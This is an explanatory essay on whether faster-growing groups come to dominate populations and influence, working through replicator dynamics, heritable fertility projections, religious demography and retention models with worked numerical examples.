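# Do the fastest-growing populations decide the long-run future?

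## What the question asks, and the arithmetic behind it

Most populations contain groups that multiply at different speeds. Some religious communities have much larger families than their neighbours, some species breed faster than others, and software minds, if anyone builds them, might multiply as fast as their owners can buy hardware. Biologists call it *selection* when a population's make-up changes because some heritable types multiply faster than others. If one group keeps outgrowing the rest, its descendants will eventually make up nearly the whole population. This arithmetic is simple and hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether its assumptions can hold for long enough, and whether the values of a group that large would govern nearly everything.

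### Two groups, two growth rates

A group's growth rate is the factor, or the percentage, by which its size changes per year or per generation. Suppose that group A starts with A₀ members and multiplies by a factor *a* each generation, while group B starts with B₀ and multiplies by *b*. After *n* generations the ratio of their sizes is

A/B = (A₀/B₀) × (a/b)ⁿ

If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, this ratio grows exponentially, so A's *share* (its fraction of the total) tends to 1.

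If a group makes up 1% of the population and its members leave 10% more successors per generation than everyone else, the ratio of the group to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. The group reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives *n* = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. At 30 years each, that is some 1,400 years. The change would be hard to notice for much of that time, because the group needs about 17 generations to reach 5% and 25 to reach 10%. It then grows from 10% to half in another 23 generations.

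The time to a majority depends much more on the size of the gap than on the size of the group at the start:

| Extra successors per generation | From 1% to half | From 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 generations (13,900 years) | 694 generations (20,800 years) |
| 10% | 48 generations (1,400 years) | 72 generations (2,200 years) |
| 50% | 11 generations (340 years) | 17 generations (510 years) |
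| 100% | 7 generations (200 years) | 10 generations (300 years) |

A group that starts ten times smaller takes only 50% longer to take over, whereas making its growth advantage ten times smaller makes the takeover take roughly ten times as long. A forecast of a takeover therefore depends less on the group's current size than on how large its advantage is and how long that advantage will last.

Thomas Malthus described this compounding in his 1798 essay on population (reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook), writing that "Population, when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio". In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher defined a way to measure it, the Malthusian parameter, which is the steady rate at which a population with given birth and death rates at each age will eventually grow, or shrink if the rate is negative. Fisher compared it to the interest rate on a loan.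 A birth is the loan, the child's own later children are the repayments, and the parameter is the rate at which the repayments exactly cover the loan.

The comparison brings out something that a count of children per family misses, which is that early repayments are worth more. Imagine two groups that both average 1.5 daughters per woman, one with 25-year generations and the other with 30-year generations. In 300 years the first fits in twelve generations and the second ten, and the first has grown 2.25 times as much. (When both groups are shrinking, the advantage goes to the one with the longer generations, because it loses members more slowly.)

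### Share is not size

The formula for relative size depends only on the ratio *a/b*, so the result is the same whether both groups grow or both shrink. In the 1% example, starting with a world population of eight billion, groups that multiply by 1.32 and 1.2 per generation reach equal size at about 50 trillion members each. If they multiply by 0.88 and 0.8 instead, they reach equal size in the same generation, at about 175,000 members each.

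The *replacement level* is the number of children per woman at which a generation exactly replaces itself, so it separates growing generations from shrinking ones. Pew Research Center puts it at around 2.1 births per woman. It is slightly above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. If we count only daughters who survive to adulthood, the replacement level is a reproductive rate of exactly 1.

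Replacement-level fertility varies from country to country because mortality does. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that it is nearer 2.20 for the world as a whole, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, an account of their paper on the economics of a shrinking world. They put world fertility in 2026 at 2.19 at most, while the United Nations puts it at 2.23. If replacement is 2.20, the first figure implies a generation about half a percent smaller than its parents', and the second implies one about 1.4% larger. The economists concede that so small a margin is within measurement error.

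Population shares can still shift when fertility is below replacement. Qazinform also gives 2025 fertility rates of 1.51 in Mexico and 0.87 in Thailand, both far too low to sustain a population. If those rates held, and ignoring migration and differences in mortality, the ratio of Mexicans to Thais would grow about 1.7-fold each generation while both populations shrank.

Population size also lags behind changes in fertility. Even if fertility has already dropped below replacement, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to go on rising until about 2056, because large generations born decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer. A group that is still growing may already have a fertility rate that will eventually shrink it.

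### The replicator equation

With more than two groups it is easier to compare each one with the average than with every rival in turn. The rule for a single generation is

new share = old share × (group's growth factor ÷ average growth factor)

where the average weights each group by its current share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) starts from this rule and, for small changes, turns it into a differential equation, known as the replicator dynamics, which it credits to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979). In its most common form, the replicator equation is

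dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),  with f̄ = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₙfₙ

Here xᵢ is the share of group *i*, fᵢ is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average rate across the whole population. A group's share grows in proportion to its own rate minus the average rate. (The encyclopedia's version also divides by the average, which changes the speed of the process but not its direction.) Biologists call fᵢ the group's *fitness*, which measures how fast a type leaves successors and doesn't imply merit. According to the encyclopedia, the "evolution" can also be cultural, a change in beliefs and norms, so a new adherent counts the same as a newborn.

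For two groups the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (the gap between the two rates). The factor x(1 − x) is greatest when a group's share is one half and close to zero when the share is very small or very large, which is why growth in the example starts slowly. One generation of a 10% advantage adds a tenth of a percentage point to a share of 1%, and 2.4 points to a share of 50%.

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applies the equation to groups with different values and plots the same case, a group that starts at 1% of the population with a 10% growth gap. His text says the group reaches 5% within seven steps. This looks like a slip, since it takes about 17 steps whether growth compounds continuously or once per step. His figure of 60% after ten steps with a 50% gap is correct for his continuous equation, but compounding once per step gives 37%. The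 difference matters little over long spans, but it is worth checking which convention lies behind any dramatic number.

The average growth rate also rises as faster-growing groups become a larger share of the population, so a group that outgrows the majority will still lose ground in the long run if any other group grows faster. Suppose the standard example includes a third group that starts at 0.1% of the population and outgrows the majority by 20% per generation. The group with the 10% advantage climbs to about 16% of the population near generation 38, then declines because the third group has pulled the average growth rate above that of the 10% group. By generation 50, the group with the 10% advantage is down to 10% of the population, and the third group is at 81%.

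### What the example takes for granted

The 1,400-year figure assumes that the gap in growth rates stays constant. Crawford's proof that the faster group's share tends to 1 requires only that its rate be higher at every moment. Strictly, that condition is too weak, because the gap can stay positive but shrink so fast that the share never approaches 1. If the 10% advantage shrinks by a tenth of itself each generation (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), the group always grows faster, but it levels off at about 2.6% of the population.

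A general fall in birth rates need not undo the forecast. Hannah Ritchie (2026), in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level*, reports that world fertility has dropped from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2. A group that had 10% more children than average at the start of that fall could still have 10% more at the end. Convergence would undo the forecast, because the fast group's rate would fall further than everyone else's.

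The arithmetic also assumes that the children of fast multipliers are fast multipliers themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard result, which goes back to Fisher. If offspring always match their parents, a population's average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, until only the fastest type remains. If offspring can differ from their parents, this is no longer guaranteed. Harris studies programs that design their successors, where a program may have little in common with its parent.

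The example also assumes that nobody switches groups, although in real communities children leave and converts join. It ignores limits on population size too. Nobody expects the Earth to hold 100 trillion people, so in the growing version of the example something must slow one or both groups long before they are equal in size. A limit that cuts both groups' growth factors in the same proportion leaves their shares what they would have been without it, but one that cuts the faster group's factor by a larger proportion could change which group ends up larger.

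Last, there has to be enough time. A group that drew level today after 48 generations would have had to start in the late sixth century and have kept its advantage ever since, which would be difficult for any human institution. With a doubling advantage, it would need only two centuries.

### What "influence" might count

Even if all the assumptions hold and the group becomes nearly everyone, whether it decides the future depends on what we measure. Writers on the subject tend to switch between three measures. For a church, the first is the number of people born to its members. The second is the number who hold its creed, which excludes children who left the faith and includes converts. The third is how much its members control, including land, money, votes, offices, schools and courts. A church could gain on the first measure and decline on the other two.

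Crawford offers a tidy way to keep these apart. A group's influence at a given time is the number of its members multiplied by the influence of the average member:

influence of group = members × average influence per member

If each member of a group that makes up 1% of the population has ten times the influence of an outsider, the group has about 9% of all influence. A group's numbers and its influence per head also have growth factors that multiply, which matters more in the long run. Suppose that, relative to everyone else, the group's numbers grow by 10% per generation and its influence per head falls by 10%. Its total influence relative to everyone else's is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each generation, so its share of influence approaches zero even as its share of the population approaches 100%.

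Greater power per head can therefore offset smaller numbers, but a fixed advantage only delays the outcome. If each outsider has ten times the weight of a member of the growing group, the group reaches half of all influence about 24 generations later than it otherwise would. It stays below half permanently only if the disparity per head keeps widening. In the 0.99 case, by the time the group is half of humanity, each of its members has less than a hundredth of an outsider's weight. Inequalities that steep have existed, but the formula cannot settle whether one could last against a majority, because that depends on institutions.

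Crawford also points out that the replicator equation can describe shares of influence directly if we count each person in proportion to their influence. The growth rate then has to combine the effects of births, conversions, wealth, alliances and seizures of power in one number, which he admits is very hard to estimate.

Writers who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about the long run, mostly because they expect different assumptions to give way. Five positions recur:

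- The fastest-growing groups take over, because differences in birth rates last, and pass from parents to children, for long enough that compounding wins.
- Keeping members matters as much as having children, since a large family adds nothing to a group that its children leave.
- Power over resources and institutions outweighs numbers, so a small group that holds both can set the terms for a large one.
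- Selection favours patience, so that people who care about the far future end up with most influence over it whatever else they value; this is Paul Christiano's argument, and Crawford wrote his paper to dispute it.
- Coordination or lock-in will end the contest, because a single world authority, or some event after which the ruling values hardly change, could fix the outcome before growth rates have had time to matter.

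## The view that the fastest-growing groups take over

People who hold this view treat human birth rates as a case of natural selection, and most of their arguments go back to Fisher. His fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) In whole generations, this is the rule given earlier for offspring that always match their parents:

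rise in average fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

Suppose half the individuals in a population leave one successor each and the other half leave three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the rule gives a rise of ½, to 2.5. Counting the successors gives the same result. Every 100 individuals leave 50 slow successors and 150 fast ones, so the fast type now makes up three quarters of the population, and the new average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. The next two generations average 2.8 and 2.93, and the average approaches 3 as the slow type's share falls towards zero.

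Fisher applied this to people, using data in which the more fertile type had about twice as many children as the less fertile one. He calculated that if the more fertile type starts at 3% of the population, the two types are almost equally common after five generations, since 3 doubled five times is 96, against 97 for the others.

### Why heritable differences in family size exist at all

Selection for higher fertility removes the heritable differences in fertility that it acts on, and it has been acting on humans for a very long time. So why would any of those differences be left?

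The usual answer is that the environment changed. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, list the shocks of the last two centuries: contraception, rising incomes, women's paid work and falling child mortality. Before these, a woman who loved babies and a woman who was indifferent to them might both have had six. Once people can choose, the difference in taste becomes a difference in family size, and natural selection can act on it again. Twin and family studies broadly fit this explanation. Parents' and children's family sizes were almost uncorrelated before the demographic transition (the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones) and modestly correlated afterwards.

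*Heritability* is the fraction of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that genetic differences account for. Fisher found that a woman had 0.21 extra children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 for each extra child her grandmother had. If daughters copied their mothers, the grandmother's effect should be about 0.21 squared, or 0.04. The effect instead roughly halved, which fits genetic inheritance better because each parent passes on half of their genes. For the same reason, Fisher doubled 0.21 to estimate heritability at about 0.4. Most later estimates are between 0.2 and 0.4.

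One much-cited figure deserves some caution. In a Danish sample, the 8.8% of people born in 1968–69 who had four or more siblings accounted for 15.1% of the births to that cohort by the end of 1994. But the cohort was then only about 26 years old, so the figure may partly show that people from large families start earlier. (Starting earlier also speeds up growth, as Fisher's comparison with a loan implies, but it is a different thing from wanting more children.)

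Collins and Richards then simulated how fast selection could reverse a fall in fertility. Their simplest model has one gene with two variants, and a shock that cuts average fertility from 3.6 children to 1.8, roughly the drop from the baby-boom peak in the United States and Australia. Women of the high-fertility type still have 3.6 children after the shock. If they are 1% of the population at the start and the high-fertility variant is dominant (one copy is enough), average fertility returns above replacement within seven generations. If the variant is recessive (a woman needs two copies), it takes 19 generations. If the high-fertility type starts at 40%, fertility is above replacement in the next generation.

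That last case is less impressive than it sounds. For the average to be 1.8 when 40% of women have 3.6 children, the other 60% must average only 0.6, and no large country had a majority with so few children when Collins and Richards wrote. They also read the small rise in rich countries' fertility, from 1.56 in 1995–2000 to 1.66 in 2005–10, as the start of a broad recovery, but fertility in those countries has since fallen again. This doesn't refute the mechanism, since a stronger opposing trend could be hiding its effect, but it shows how easy it is to mistake a temporary rise for the effect of selection.

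### Replacing the United Nations' fixed long-run birth rate

The best-known forecast built on heritable fertility appeared in 2019. Collins and Page, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, took over the United Nations' method of projecting population and changed one part of it. The UN model puts a country through a decline in fertility and then, once the decline is over, lets fertility wobble around a fixed long-run average:

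next fertility = μ + ρ × (current fertility − μ) + random noise

Here μ is the country's long-run average, and ρ, a number below 1, sets how slowly fertility returns to it. Collins and Page kept the UN's treatment of the decline but replaced this last phase with an equation that animal breeders use for any heritable trait:

next fertility = current fertility + (h² ÷ g) × (θ − current fertility) + random noise

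The symbol h² is heritability, which they set at 0.3, and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation, which they set at six. The symbol θ is the number of children in the family that the average child comes from. If one family has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. The example of Fisher's theorem gave the same numbers because θ exceeds average fertility by exactly the variance divided by the mean. The equation is Fisher's theorem with a smaller effect, because children only partly take after their parents.

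Collins and Page had to assume a distribution of family sizes, and they chose the Poisson, which is standard for counts of independent events. Its variance equals its mean, so variance divided by mean is always 1. Selection therefore adds 0.3 of a child per generation, or 0.05 every five years, at every level of fertility. Over the seventeen steps from 2010–15 to 2095–2100, that adds 0.85 of a child, which would take Europe from about 1.6 to about 2.45. The full simulation gives 2.46.

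| Median projection for the end of the century | UN-style baseline | With heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North American fertility | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | about 800 million |
| North American population | about 500 million | 650 million |

The projections for Africa hardly differ, because the new equation applies only after a country's fertility has finished declining, and most African countries had not reached that point. Collins and Page estimate a less than 5% chance that world population will stabilise this century. An earlier projection using the UN's method put the chance at 30%.

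The constant push also makes the model unsuitable for predicting where a population ends up. In the example of Fisher's theorem, selection weakens as the slower-growing type disappears, but here it never weakens, because the Poisson assumption keeps renewing the variation. Over the 1,400 years of the earlier 1% example, the equation would add 14 children per woman. It is a reasonable approximation over three generations, which is how Collins and Page used it.

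Even over the short run, Collins and Page's argument depends on no new shock or fashion pushing fertility down again, an assumption they state openly. They discuss a model by Kolk and colleagues (2014) in which people inherit a preference for large or small families but pick up lifestyles from others. A new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly, and fertility drops. Fertility later recovers as the people who want large families despite that lifestyle multiply. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep arriving, fertility can stay low. Collins and Page suggest that people may by now be adapted to most of the shocks modern life can bring, with contraception nearly perfect and child mortality near zero, so that only something of a new kind could hold the recovery back. One example they give is virtual reality attractive enough to change how much people see each other.

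So far, the forces pushing fertility down have been stronger than Collins and Page's projection allowed for. The UN's figure for world fertility in 2026, 2.23 children per woman, is already about what they expected for the end of the century.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also has a historical doubt. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that selection should be about to reverse the fall in fertility when it hasn't done so in the last few centuries and didn't reverse the long declines of the Greek and Roman worlds, though he concedes that it might. A researcher who co-wrote the 2019 paper replied under the post that anyone who expects a permanent cultural decline has to explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates every generation. I think the reply is fair, but the effect accumulates only if transmission holds up from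 one generation to the next, and Arenberg and colleagues (2022) dispute that such transmission is enough for long-run growth.

### When a creed spreads along with the birth rate

People who inherit a gene for liking babies needn't share any particular politics or religion. Europe's fertility could return to 2.46 children per woman while its values stayed much the same or became quite different. Birth rates can shape values only if some belief is passed on along with high fertility.

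In his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argues that the strictly religious will outgrow the secular. They have more children than their neighbours and raise them to stay in the faith, while secular populations have too few children to replace themselves and depend on recruiting other people's children. Strictness matters to the argument because moderate believers, who may have somewhat larger families than secular people, lose many of their children to secular life. Strict groups have ways to keep theirs, such as demanding rules, separate schools and marriage within the faith.

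Higher birth rates among religious people extend well beyond a few famous sects. The Institute for Family Studies' *World Family Map 2019* reports that religious people have more children even in low-fertility societies in the Americas, Europe, East Asia and Oceania. The researchers also tested whether this link is weakening, as one would expect if birth rates now depended mainly on equality between men and women, and religion lowered them by promoting traditional gender roles. They found that the link is slightly stronger than in the recent past, and that religious people have retreated from marriage much less than others have. These results average over everyone who counts as religious, so they support the idea of a persistent gap but don't show that it is wide enough for the fastest-growing groups to take over, or that children raised in those groups stay in them.

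Religion and genes may also act together to raise fertility. Collins and Richards describe a 2011 model by Rowthorn in which a disposition to be religious is heritable. In the model, religious people have more children, so the disposition spreads and fertility rises.

### Galiani and Sosa's model

*Composition Beats Collapse*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by the economists Galiani and Sosa (2025), is the most ambitious attempt to quantify Kaufmann's kind of argument. It builds on a model of cultural transmission that Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published in 2001.

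In the original model, which *Horizontal vs Vertical Transmission of Fertility Preferences* (2024) summarises, each family has one parent and one child, and the child is born without either of the two cultural traits in the population. The parent knows how common its own trait is and decides how much effort to put into passing it on. Call the chance that this effort succeeds τ. If it fails, the child takes the trait of somebody it meets, and if a fraction q of the population shares the parent's trait, the chance of picking it up that way is q. So

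chance that the child ends up with the parent's trait = τ + (1 − τ) × q

Parents in a large majority can rely mostly on their neighbours to pass on their way of life, because q is close to 1. If a group makes up 2% of the population, q is 0.02 and transmission depends almost entirely on τ. Parents in such a group who care about passing on their way of life therefore have reason to try harder than majority parents do, which helps to explain why small, distinctive groups aren't absorbed into the population around them.

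In Galiani and Sosa's model, parents choose how many children to have and how much effort to spend on socialising them. A group's future therefore depends partly on how many children its members have and how many of those children keep its identity. Its next generation consists of the daughters it keeps plus any who join from other groups. If the daughters it keeps outnumber the previous generation, the group grows regardless of what happens to other groups.

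This is also how a shrinking population can start growing again without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose that 2% of people belong to a group that multiplies by 1.3 each generation, after losses, and that the other 98% multiply by 0.8. The total falls for eight generations, to about a third of its starting level. By then the two groups are about equal in size, and the total starts to rise because one group's growth outweighs the other's decline. It passes its starting level in the fifteenth generation, with hardly anyone left from the original majority. A nation with a birth rate below replacement therefore won't necessarily die out if some group within it stays above replacement. Galiani and Sosa apply the same reasoning to the world, and hold that extinction is unlikely even if every country stays below replacement.

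Galiani and Sosa calibrated their model to data for the United States and the world and ran it forward ten generations. In the world version, the population becomes more religious and Islam becomes the largest religious tradition. Galiani and Sosa say they aren't trying to forecast the fate of particular groups.

A blog post, *you can make future population decline* (2026), examines the inputs to Galiani and Sosa's American results and finds that the total population shrinks when they sort Americans by race but grows when they sort the same people by religion. Its objection is that an average over subgroups should be the same however the groups are drawn, so a change of labels shouldn't create population growth.

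I think this claim is too strong as stated. It holds for the first generation but not for later ones. In the example above, the whole population multiplies by 0.81 at first. If we sorted those people by eye colour, and eye colour were unrelated to family size, both groups would multiply by 0.81, and a model that treated each group as uniform would show them shrinking forever. Sorting by the trait that parents pass on together with large families would reveal the small growing group that the eye-colour averages hide. If religion is that trait, the religious version could be the more informative of the two.

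The post's more detailed complaint is harder to answer. The two versions don't use the same measure of fertility:

- The racial version uses the total fertility rate for 2023, the number of children a woman would have if that year's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Among the large groups Hispanic Americans have the highest, at 1.946. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders reach 2.218.
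- The religious version uses completed fertility, the number of children that women past childbearing age actually had. Mormons have 3.4 and Muslims 2.4.

Completed fertility includes births from two decades ago or more, when Americans had more children. The religious version therefore starts with higher national fertility than the racial one, before any selection. It also assumes bigger differences between groups in both fertility and retention.

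These choices matter a great deal because growth compounds. A group with 3.4 children per woman that kept all of them in the group would multiply by about 1.6 per generation and grow more than a hundredfold in ten generations. A group with 2.218 would not double in that time, and since Pacific Islanders are well under 1% of Americans, they could not return the national total to growth. I think the post is right to accept the changes in relative shares within each version as plausible and to reject the comparison between versions. A return to growth is possible in principle, but in this calibration it depends on the assumption that past family sizes will last for ten generations.

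### Why Hanson thinks the winners will be insular

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he writes that world fertility has been falling fairly consistently for about 250 years, and that every local exception so far has been temporary. He thinks a large enough subsidy per child could reverse the decline in principle, and that governments could fund it with debt that the children would later repay. But voters would have to want it, and most people treasure the habits that would need to change. He says that past societies that lamented their falling birth rates and tried to raise them consistently failed.

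He expects world population to soon start falling fast. Unless full artificial general intelligence or an end to ageing arrives first, he thinks the economy and innovation will shrink with it. He thinks the decline will end through the rise of groups like the Amish, a traditional Protestant community in North America that, by his figure, has doubled every two decades for over a century. He compares them to the early Christians, who he says outbred the rest of the Roman Empire.

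Hanson thinks most discussions of fertility overlook insularity. People who worry about birth rates look for something that would raise them, such as religion or cheaper housing, and forget that any group which adopts it will still live in a world culture that favors small families. Nations once had quite different cultures and resisted foreign influence, but they converged anyway, so a group that wants to keep having large families needs more insulation than national borders and languages have provided. The Amish insulate themselves by limiting cars, phones, the internet and outside schooling, all of which bring members into contact with outsiders. Hanson thinks only a few groups have managed this in recent centuries. He cites the Mormons as a warning because they have stayed close enough to mainstream culture that they may adopt its habits, including small families.

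Rejecting modern technology would normally put a group at a disadvantage, but Hanson argues that the disadvantage shrinks if the rest of the world is no longer innovating much and is losing its economies of scale. He admits that such groups would have trouble running an entire economy and defending themselves, but he still rates their chances above those of any competitor he can identify. He says humanity will go extinct if no group succeeds.

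I think the most serious problem, raised in a reader's comment under the essay, is that an insular group may eventually grow too large to stay insular. The Amish way of life depends on small rural communities, and the United States could not hold 300 million people living like that. As the Amish multiply, they would have to move into towns, where contact with everyone else would bring their birth rate down.

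Hanson doesn't welcome the prospect. The communities he has in mind are fundamentalist, and he expects them to discard much of what the present world values. He advises people who dislike this to treat the future majority as customers. They should work out which of our achievements those communities could value by their own standards, separate these from the parts they would find offensive, and make them simple, small and modular enough to try one at a time. Economists, for example, could separate what they know about reaching social goals in general from what they know about reaching the goals of recent societies. He warns against slipping in democracy or tolerance alongside useful knowledge, since the recipients will notice and then distrust everyone else's help too. He also asks the declining majority not to force such groups to assimilate while they are still small. Forced assimilation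 would be quite feasible, but he thinks it would remove the most likely escape from extinction.

### What all the versions assume

These arguments differ on whether parents pass on genes, a creed or a whole way of life, but they all depend on the same few assumptions.

For the fastest-growing groups to take over, the gap in fertility between them and their neighbours has to last. We can test whether it does by following a group and its neighbours through successive generations and checking whether the ratio of their completed family sizes drifts towards 1.

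The view also requires children to resemble their parents, in family size for the genetic versions and in religious membership for the religious ones. The resemblance in family size varies more than a fixed heritability of 0.3 suggests. Using survey data from 40 developing countries, Vogl found in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* that this resemblance breaks down when a country's fertility begins to fall, then strengthens as the decline continues. He attributes this to more skilled people going from having larger families to having smaller ones. Presumably the children of large, skilled families are also skilled and among the first to have fewer children. So inheritance of family size can fail just when a society is changing fastest, although its later strengthening supports the view that selection eventually prevails.

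Selection must then outpace whatever is lowering fertility for everybody. In the Collins–Page model, selection raises fertility by 0.3 of a child per generation. As a rough comparison, the UN figures that Collins and Richards cite show fertility in developed countries falling from 2.81 in 1950–55 to 1.66 in 2005–10, or about 0.6 of a child per 30-year generation. If selection was already raising fertility during those years, the forces lowering it were even stronger than this net decline shows. For the view to hold, those forces must weaken or there must be a group they don't reach, which is the role insularity plays in Hanson's argument.

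For a fast-growing group to take over, the conditions that make it grow must last as it gets larger. A sect that grows from 400,000 people to 100 million may be unable to keep its schools, farms and marriage customs, and the majority may no longer tolerate it. Early signs of this would be falling birth rates and retention in the group's largest or most urban branches.

Finally, a fast-growing group can decide the long-run future only if it keeps its values as it grows and its numbers bring it influence. The heritable-fertility models don't cover either condition. Hanson expects a takeover but doubts that the winners would keep their values. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he writes that if the Amish or the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) replaced everyone else, their culture might start out healthier than ours, but he would expect it to drift too, unless they were better than we are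 at limiting change or at keeping up variety and selection among cultures.

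## The view that keeping members matters as much as having children

A community with large families won't grow if most of the children leave. People who hold this view accept that some groups have more children than others and that children tend to take after their parents. They deny that these two facts are enough to make a fertile group grow, let alone take over.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues make this case in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), using a model simple enough to work by hand. They argue against forecasts like those of Collins and Page, in which selection eventually returns the world to population growth. In their model, the conditions for a high-fertility group to increase its share of the population are easier to meet than the conditions for population growth.

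### Two types of mother

The model divides women into a high type and a low type. A high-type woman has H daughters on average, where H is above 1, and a low-type woman has L, which is below 1. (Counting only daughters keeps the replacement level at exactly 1 and avoids the question of who marries whom.) A high-type mother's daughter grows up to be high type with probability *r*, the high type's retention, and otherwise becomes low type. A low-type mother's daughter stays low type with probability *s*. Four numbers then carry one generation to the next:

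| | Per high-type mother | Per low-type mother |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters who become high type | r × H | (1 − s) × L |
| Daughters who become low type | (1 − r) × H | s × L |

Mathematicians call such a grid a matrix. Multiplying each entry in the top row by the number of mothers in its column and adding the results gives the number of high-type women in the next generation. The same calculation with the bottom row gives the number of low-type women.

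The simplest case is one in which nobody joins the high type from outside, so *s* is 1 and the top right entry is zero. The high type then multiplies by r × H each generation, and it shrinks if

r × H < 1

The low type can't sustain itself either, so the whole population shrinks too. Whether a group holds its numbers depends on its retention rate multiplied by its birth rate, so a 10% rise in retention helps it exactly as much as a 10% rise in births. With 1.2 daughters per woman, a group must keep at least 83% of them to hold its numbers. With 1.5 daughters it must keep two thirds, and with 3 daughters, or roughly six children, only one third. But retention can't exceed 100%, so a group that already keeps 95% of its children can gain little more from retention, while it could still have larger families.

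If outsiders can join, the high type can afford to lose more of its own children. Arenberg and colleagues show that the population still shrinks if

r < (1 − HL + L(H − 1)s) ÷ (H(1 − L))

which reduces to r < 1/H when *s* is 1. They assume fixed probabilities for convenience. In supplementary versions the probabilities drift over time or depend on how common each type is, and one version has two sexes who must find partners. The population declines in all of them, even though the high type always has more than one daughter per woman and keeps a larger fraction of its daughters than the low type does.

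### A fertile group in a shrinking population

In their worked example, high-type women have an average of 1.2 daughters and low-type women 0.33. The high type keeps 80% of its daughters, so of the 120 born to 100 high-type mothers, 96 stay and 24 leave. The low type keeps 75%, so of the 33 born to 100 low-type mothers, about 25 stay and 8 join the high type.

On its own, the high type would lose 4% per generation. Converts make up part of the loss, depending on how many low-type women there are. If there are *k* low-type women for every high-type woman, the high type multiplies by 0.96 + 0.0825k each generation and the low type by 0.2475 + 0.24/k. Leavers from the high type quickly increase the number of low-type women when there are few of them, but that number falls when there are many. The mix settles where the two factors are equal, at a *k* of about 0.325. High-type women then make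 up 75.5% of the population, and both types multiply by 0.987 each generation.

The population therefore shrinks by about 1.3% per generation and halves in about 52 generations, or 1,600 years. Retention of 81.3% instead of 80% would have stopped the decline.

A survey of this population would show that daughters' fertility resembles their mothers'. If every woman had exactly her type's average number of daughters, each extra daughter a mother had would be associated with 0.55 more daughters for her own daughter, well over twice the resemblance Fisher found. Arenberg and colleagues think much of the literature draws the wrong conclusion from such a resemblance. Even if one group also has above-replacement fertility, the resemblance isn't enough to determine whether the population will grow.

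### Growing is harder than gaining share

None of this stops the high type from becoming the majority. Start the same example with 1,000 women, of whom 10 are high type. After four generations there are only 148 women left, but 110 of them are high type, so the group has gone from 1% of the population to 74% while the population fell by 85%. (Most of the early gain comes from converts, because the low type is so large at the start and a quarter of its daughters switch.)

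The claim that total population will eventually grow is separate from the claim that fertile groups will make up more and more of it. The paper's title denies only that inheritance guarantees the first. The second matters more for whose values shape the future, and it has a different test. If nobody joins from outside, a fertile group keeps a lasting share when its retention times its reproductive rate exceeds the other group's reproductive rate, whether or not that product exceeds 1.

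Suppose that the fertile group has 1.2 daughters per woman and everyone else has 0.8, and that children leave the fertile group but never join it:

| Retention | Retention × rate | Fertile group's long-run share | Long-run change in total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.72 | 0% | −20% per generation |
| 75% | 0.90 | 25% | −10% per generation |
| 90% | 1.08 | 70% | +8% per generation |

Women in the fertile group have 50% more daughters in every row. At 60% retention, the group shrinks to nothing relative to its neighbours. At 75%, it remains a quarter of a shrinking population. It passes both tests only at 90%.

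A group needs higher retention to hold a lasting majority than to hold a lasting share of the population, because those who leave and their descendants add to the rest of the population. In this example, a lasting majority requires retention above 83%. A group that loses more than half its children and gains no converts can never hold a lasting majority, however large its families are, because it produces more outsiders than members in each generation.

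### When people can move both ways

In the earlier example of a group with a 10% advantage, the faster-growing group's share approached 100% because nobody switched groups. Even a little switching in both directions changes that long-run share.

Suppose there are any number of groups, with fixed reproductive rates and fixed chances of moving between them, and suppose that a family line can get from any group to any other, if necessary in several steps. A daughter of strict believers might join a moderate church, her daughter might give up religion, and a later descendant might convert back to the strict group. A standard result about matrices, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, then implies that all the groups end up growing or shrinking at one common rate. Their shares stop changing, and none of the shares is zero. (At least one group must keep some of its own children, since otherwise the shares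 could go round in a cycle forever.)

Faster groups still end up larger than they otherwise would, but they stop pulling away. As a group comes to outnumber the others, it sends them more leavers and they have fewer people to send back. The 10% example shows how little switching it takes:

| Children who switch, in each direction | Faster group's long-run share | Value of a slower-group member to the distant future, relative to a faster-group member |
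|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 68% | 42% |
| 10% | 59% | 63% |

If one child in twenty in each of two groups switches to the other, and one group has a permanent 10% advantage in births, that group's share of the population levels off at about two thirds.

The last column shows *reproductive value*, how much one individual of a given type contributes to the distant future population relative to an individual of another type. A group's own birth rate is a poor guide to this because some of its descendants will live in other groups and multiply at those groups' rates.

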